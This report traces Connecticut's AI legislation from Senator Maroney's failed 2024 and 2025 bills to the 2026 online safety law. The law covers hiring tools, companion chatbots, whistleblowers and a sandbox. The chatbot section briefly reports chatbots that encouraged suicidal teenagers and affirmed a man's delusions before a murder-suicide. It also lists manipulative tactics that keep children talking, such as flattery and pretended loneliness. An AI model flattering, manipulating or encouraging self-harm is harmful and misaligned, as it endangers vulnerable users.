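Lamont's administration objected mainly to the first seven sections, which contained the rules for developers and deployers. House Speaker Matt Ritter, a Democrat, warned Maroney that he was unlikely to call a vote unless Maroney dealt with those concerns. Maroney narrowed the bill, but the governor still opposed it. On April 24, 2024, the Senate passed it 24 to 12 along party lines. CT Mirror called the vote a surprise and an unusually public break with Lamont.

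The privacy law had passed the same chamber two years earlier with no votes against it. Hwang, who had praised Maroney throughout the podcast six months before, voted against the AI bill. "I dearly want to support this bill," he said, but he was not sure what it would do, and he noted that the privacy law had taken several years. Other Republicans feared unintended consequences and burdens on business. Saud Anwar, a Democratic senator and physician, replied that insurers were already using algorithms to deny medical claims within a second.

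The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, opposed the bill, while Microsoft and IBM supported it. Maroney said Google had moved from opposed to neutral. The support from Microsoft and IBM fits Bennett's argument that very large companies could comply more easily than small ones, but it also suggests that at least some developers could manage the duties. According to Newsday (2024), some advocates thought the bill was now too weak and wanted to restore a requirement that companies tell consumers more before using AI to make decisions about them.

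Lamont objected mainly because he did not want Connecticut to go first and thought the rules would send AI start-ups to Georgia or Texas. "I'm just not convinced that you want 50 states each doing their own thing," he said, as quoted in *Connecticut swings big on AI regulation* (Lazzaro, 2024). If the federal government did not act, he wanted governors to work on the problem together. Maroney's multistate group was already attempting something close to this with legislators, but it could not guarantee that any other state would pass a similar bill. Lamont did support a smaller bill against election deepfakes and AI-generated pornography.

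Ritter told CT Mirror that the administration would have to say outright that it would veto the bill. Lamont then said he would veto it. The Senate's 24 votes were exactly enough to override a veto if nobody changed sides, but the House would have had to override it too. Ritter did not call a vote, and the bill died when the session ended on May 8.

Maroney said, "It's disappointing Connecticut is losing its chance to lead in the AI space" (Newsday, 2024). He promised a "better bill" with a "bigger coalition" the next year (Pluribus News, *Connecticut AI regulation bill crumbles amid Gov's veto threat*).

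### Colorado goes first

Colorado passed a similar bill the same month. Its law was the first comprehensive state AI law in the country, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), a brief by the Connecticut legislature's research office. Robert Rodriguez, the majority leader of Colorado's Senate, sat on the multistate group's steering committee. Maroney hoped that Colorado's law would help him in 2025, because Connecticut would no longer have to be first.

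The Colorado law never took effect. Legislators kept trying to revise it, and on May 14, 2026, six weeks before it was due to start, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement. Rodriguez was one of the sponsors, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The new law drops the duty of care against algorithmic discrimination, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). The law now covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions, rather than high-risk AI systems. Companies that use these tools must meet transparency and documentation requirements and respect certain consumer rights.

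Colorado's experience supports Lamont's first objection, since Colorado went first, spent two years revising its law, and then dropped the law's central duty. We can learn much less from it about whether such a law would drive start-ups away, because no company ever had to comply with it.

The replacement is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, though a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that in October 2026, business groups asked Colorado's attorney general to reconsider the proposed rules for applying the new law, partly because they would have little time to comply.

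## From a second defeat to an enacted AI law, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025, eight months after a veto threat killed the 2024 AI bill, Maroney and Lamont appeared together at the opening of the Connecticut Online AI Academy. It offers free courses through Charter Oak State College, the state's public online college, and Google provides much of the material. The academy had been part of the 2024 bill, and Charter Oak kept working on it after the bill died. The Lamont administration supported the work because it wanted to connect education to some 100,000 open jobs. CT Mirror reported that one of the first three classes was already full. It also cited a 2023 warning from the Brookings Institution that nobody had thoroughly examined which certificates of this kind employers accept.

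Lamont said Maroney understood the stakes on training "better than anybody." Lamont still disagreed with him about regulation, saying a rule against biased algorithms "can go any of a million different ways."

On March 27, 2025, Maroney and Hubert Delany, a Democratic representative from Stamford, announced a legislative AI Caucus. Its main goal was to champion that year's AI bill, according to the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney & Representative Delany Announce Creation of AI Caucus* (2025). A House partner made sense because the 2024 bill had died there, but a caucus could do little about a veto threat.

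### The 2025 AI bill

The 2025 AI bill was again Senate Bill 2. In its original form, it required companies to assess the impact of their AI systems every year and to reduce the risk of algorithmic discrimination. Late amendments weakened both requirements to make the bill more acceptable to Lamont, according to Hartford Business Journal's *What are the new AI laws in Connecticut?*

The Senate passed the amended bill in mid-May. By then Maroney was presenting it mainly as a disclosure bill. Companies would have had to tell people when they were interacting with an AI, and when AI was helping to make decisions about their job, credit, housing or health care. Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Senate Passage of Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2025) also described a new AI Safety Institute, which would have encouraged businesses to assess their AI systems and given them tools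 to do it. The Department of Labor would have tracked the jobs that AI created and destroyed.

Lamont threatened a veto anyway, and Ritter again did not call a vote. Dan O'Keefe, the governor's chief innovation officer, said the bill's message to companies was that "you can't take risks here." He also thought it was too early for a state with 1 percent of the country's population to be among the first to regulate AI. Maroney had hoped that Colorado's 2024 law would answer that objection, but evidently it did not. O'Keefe's complaint about risk-taking fits the original bill better than the amended one, since a company can disclose that it uses AI and still take risks with it.

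Several parts of the bill became law in other ways. The state budget included $500,000 for the academy and $100,000 for AI training at Boys and Girls Clubs, including $25,000 for the club in Milford. The legislature also made it a crime, from October 2025, to share synthetic intimate images of people without their consent.

Senate Bill 1295, which amended the Connecticut Data Privacy Act in 2025, dealt more directly with the subject of the failed bill. Companies that collect sensitive data now have to tell consumers if they use personal data to train large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Consumers can keep their data out of automated systems that make significant decisions about them, and question those decisions. If a decision is about housing, they can also correct wrong information and have the company reconsider.

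The Hartford Business Journal lists employment among the decisions covered. But Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, write in *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* that these rights are of little practical use to job applicants, because Connecticut's privacy law does not cover people acting as employees or applicants. Another 2025 bill, Senate Bill 1484, would have dealt with AI in the workplace directly, but it got no further than the Judiciary Committee. Hiring was therefore still a gap when Maroney told Pluribus News that he would try again.

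### Federal pre-emption

While the state bill was failing, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Maroney opposed the ban, saying on June 26, 2025, that it would stop states from protecting children online, fighting deepfake pornography, regulating self-driving cars and enforcing their existing privacy laws. He called it an overreach into states' rights and appealed to New England's tradition of local control, according to the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney Responds to Trump's Push to Ban State Level AI Regulation* (2025).

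The US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI laws from the federal budget bill. Maroney compared such laws to a "neighborhood watch for computer programs" in Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney Responds to Senate Rejection of Federal Ban on State AI Laws* (2025). He said working families should not have to wait a decade for oversight of systems that affect their jobs, loans and government services.

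President Trump then issued an executive order against state AI regulation, and Maroney, Looney and Duff opposed it on December 12, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats. The order did not stop Connecticut from legislating in 2026. Marmor and colleagues thought the administration might still sue to block the state's new law.

### Agreement with the governor

In February 2026 the General Law Committee took up Senate Bill 5, "An Act Concerning Online Safety." This time Lamont helped write the bill. *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, 2026) describes it as a joint effort by Lamont, Attorney General William Tong and Maroney, and Lamont thanked Maroney for working with his office to develop it.

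A comparison of the three bills shows that Maroney had given up the parts Lamont disliked most. The new bill also combined the AI rules with rules Lamont wanted on children's social media use, so a veto would have blocked both. Lamont's statement on signing the bill was mostly about social media companies that addict children, as was Tong's.

Connecticut was no longer going first, either, because eight other states had rules for companion chatbots by the time Lamont signed the bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. Lamont had also changed his mind about waiting for the federal government, saying, "We can no longer wait for Washington, D.C. to do the right thing."

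The committee approved the bill 21 to 0 in March. On April 21 the Senate replaced the committee's entire text and passed the new version 32 to 4. The House passed the same version 131 to 17 on May 1, according to LegiScan's *CT SB00005* (2026). Democrats had 25 senators and 102 representatives, so at least seven Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House must have voted for it. In 2024 every Republican senator had voted no.

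Lamont signed the bill, which became Public Act 26-15, on May 27, 2026, according to the legislature's official history of *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Marmor and colleagues give the date as May 29, and the governor's office announced the signing on June 2, but the legislature's record is the better authority.

### Hiring tools, from 2024 to 2026

The rules on AI in hiring show most clearly how much Maroney conceded:

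| | 2024 AI bill | 2025 AI bill | 2026 AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Jobs, loans, housing, health care and several others | Much the same range | Jobs only |
| Risk or impact assessments | Required of companies using high-risk AI systems | Yearly in the original; weakened by amendment | None |
| Algorithmic discrimination | Developers and users must take reasonable care to prevent it | Duty to reduce it in the original; weakened by amendment | No separate duty; existing discrimination law applies |
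| Notice that AI is in use | Yes | Yes | Yes, with details of the tool and the data |
| Reasons for a rejection, and an appeal | Yes | Not among the duties Maroney described | No |

The 2026 law covers software whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision to hire, promote, discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that uses such a program to rank job applicants must tell each applicant in writing, before making a decision, that it uses the program and what the program's name and purpose are. The notice must also say what kinds of personal data the program analyzes, where the data come from and how the program assesses them. The developer must either give the employer the information it needs for the notice or agree by contract to send the notices itself. Either company can withhold trade secrets, but must say that it is doing so and why.

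A factor is substantial only if it "meaningfully alters" the outcome. The employer makes that judgment first, so an employer that believes its recruiters would have made the same choices without the ranking might decide that it does not have to notify anyone.

The committee's draft seems to have been stricter than the enacted law. The summary by Marmor and colleagues was probably based on the draft, because it refers to hiring "processes," the draft's word, where the law has "technology." The summary includes a duty to explain a rejection and let the applicant correct the data behind it, and it counts any factor "capable of altering" the outcome. Neither is in the enacted text. Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, also told employers to prepare explanations of adverse decisions, although the law's hiring sections do not require any.

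The law amends the state's existing ban on employment discrimination instead of creating a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. An employer cannot use its reliance on a hiring tool as a defense. A court or the state's human rights commission may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how well and how recently it did so, and what it did about the results. The Future of Privacy Forum therefore concludes that the law strongly encourages testing without requiring it.

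The encouragement will be stronger if employers think they are likely to face a complaint. The notices should help a little, because they will name the tool for applicants, and a lawyer could then look for the same pattern at other employers that use it. But a rejected applicant will not learn how much the tool contributed to the decision, which the 2024 bill would have required the employer to disclose. The change to discrimination law took effect on October 1, 2026, but the notice rules apply only to tools that employers deploy on or after October 1, 2027.

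### Chatbots and minors

The chatbot rules were new in 2026. Maroney's office justified them in *Senator Maroney Leads Passage of Bill to Protect Residents from AI Harms* (Connecticut Senate Democrats, 2026) by citing teenagers who had told chatbots they were suicidal and received encouragement. It also cited a man in Greenwich, Connecticut, who killed his mother and himself after a chatbot repeatedly affirmed his delusions.

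The rules apply to any "artificial intelligence companion," which the law defines as an AI system that converses in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. Customer service bots, video game characters, simple voice assistants and single-task tools are exempt if they meet certain conditions. A general-purpose chatbot that remembers its users seems to be covered, since none of the exemptions clearly fits it.

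From January 1, 2027, the operator of such a chatbot must have a public protocol for users in danger. It must use "evidence-based methods" to detect messages that clearly indicate a risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence, and keep the chatbot from encouraging any of them. The chatbot must then refer the user to help, including the 988 suicide prevention line. If the user sends another such message, the next referral must follow clinical best practice. The operator must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human. If a reasonable person might mistake it for one, the operator must display a permanent notice or repeat a notice during long conversations, every hour for minors and every three hours for adults.

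Operators that know or have reason to believe a user is under 18 must also have safeguards against romantic or sexual exchanges, encouragement of eating disorders or drug use, and advice not to seek help from a professional or a trusted adult. The law also lists manipulative techniques for keeping a child in conversation, including excessive praise, pretended loneliness or guilt when the child wants to leave, and requests for money to keep the relationship going. These operators must also give parents tools to manage screen time.

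Whether families can sue is less clear. The section on minors leaves enforcement "solely" to the attorney general, but it lacks the sentence in neighboring sections that expressly rules out private lawsuits. Marmor and colleagues write that users and parents can sue, the Future of Privacy Forum writes that they cannot, and Davis Wright Tremaine's summary includes both claims. The word "solely" favors the forum's reading, though a family's lawyer could point to the missing sentence.

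The social media rules start a year later. Platforms will need a parent's permission to show a minor a feed that an algorithm has personalized. Even then, the default limit will be one hour a day, with no notifications between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m. unless a parent changes the settings.

### Whistleblowers and the sandbox

The law also protects employees of frontier developers, meaning companies that train AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It covers those who work on severe risks and report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk." The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or acting without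 meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

Frontier developers may not retaliate against these employees. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also set up an anonymous reporting channel by January 1, 2027, tell the employee who made a report what they did about it, and share reports with their directors at least quarterly. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company of that size. The attorney general can also ask a court to order a company to comply, which will probably matter more.

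The law requires a plan for a regulatory sandbox, which would let companies test new products for a limited time under lighter rules. The governor's office announced that the law "establishes" a sandbox, but the state's economic development commissioner must first look into a shared program with other states and recommend legislation by January 1, 2028. A shared program would suit Maroney, who had wanted state laws to work together since his first privacy law.

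The main provisions take effect in stages:

| Date | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|
| October 1, 2026 | Whistleblower protections; the change to employment discrimination law; hidden labels on AI-generated images, audio and video from large providers; clear terms for AI subscriptions; disclosure of whether mass layoffs are related to AI |
| December 31, 2026 | Deadline to establish the AI Academy under the new law |
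| January 1, 2027 | Chatbot rules; anonymous reporting at large frontier developers |
| October 1, 2027 | Notices to job applicants and employees |
| January 1, 2028 | Social media rules; sandbox recommendations |

The attorney general may give a company 60 days to fix a violation of the hiring rules, but only if the violation occurs by the end of 2027. This covers only the first three months that the notice requirements are in effect.

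### Objections, and plans for 2027

Companies have some reason to complain that parts of the law are vague. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the law does not define "evidence-based methods," "clinical best practices" or "inappropriate emotional dependence," so operators will have to guess how much they must do to comply. The law also gives no state agency the power to explain which methods of checking a social media user's age are acceptable. Courts may strike down some of the social media rules before they take effect. A judge had recently blocked a similar one-hour limit in Virginia, according to the forum.

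The AI hiring rules are probably safer. Marmor and colleagues point out that the law never uses the term "algorithmic discrimination," which helped prompt a legal challenge to Colorado's original act.

People who wanted a stronger law can point to California and New York, which require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Connecticut only protects those developers' employees who speak up. Tong called the law "an important first step" on AI. The law creates a new working group to propose rules for general-purpose AI models, study a special court for technology cases and recommend whether to set up a permanent AI council. In July 2026 Maroney called for a bill in 2027 like Illinois's law on severe harms from AI.

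In 2026 the legislature also passed Senate Bill 4, a privacy bill that Maroney led through the Senate in April and Lamont signed. It sets up a registry of data brokers (companies that trade in personal information) and a way for people to have their data deleted. It also regulates the use of personal data to set prices, covers genetic tests sold directly to consumers, and updates the Connecticut Data Privacy Act.

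Maroney almost certainly won a fifth Senate term in November 2026. Democrats kept all 25 of their Senate seats, including the 14th District, according to *Senate Democrats Win Largest CT Senate Majority Ever* (CT Capitol Dispatch, 2026). *Democrats on track for historic Connecticut Senate majority* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) does not include him among the departing Democrats it names.

Lamont won re-election too, but a veto threat from him may be less effective now. Before the election, Democrats had one more seat in each chamber than they needed to override a veto on their own. They now have at least 32 of the 36 Senate seats, and in the House they projected at least 111 of the 151, according to Pazniokas (2026), in *Blue wave crashes over CT General Assembly*. With those totals, they could lose the votes of eight senators and ten representatives and still override him.

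However, Maroney is losing an important ally in Looney, who chose him to lead the General Law Committee in 2020 and twice made his AI bill a priority. Looney did not run again and retires in January. The next Senate leader will decide whether Maroney continues to lead the committee in the session that opens on January 6, 2027.
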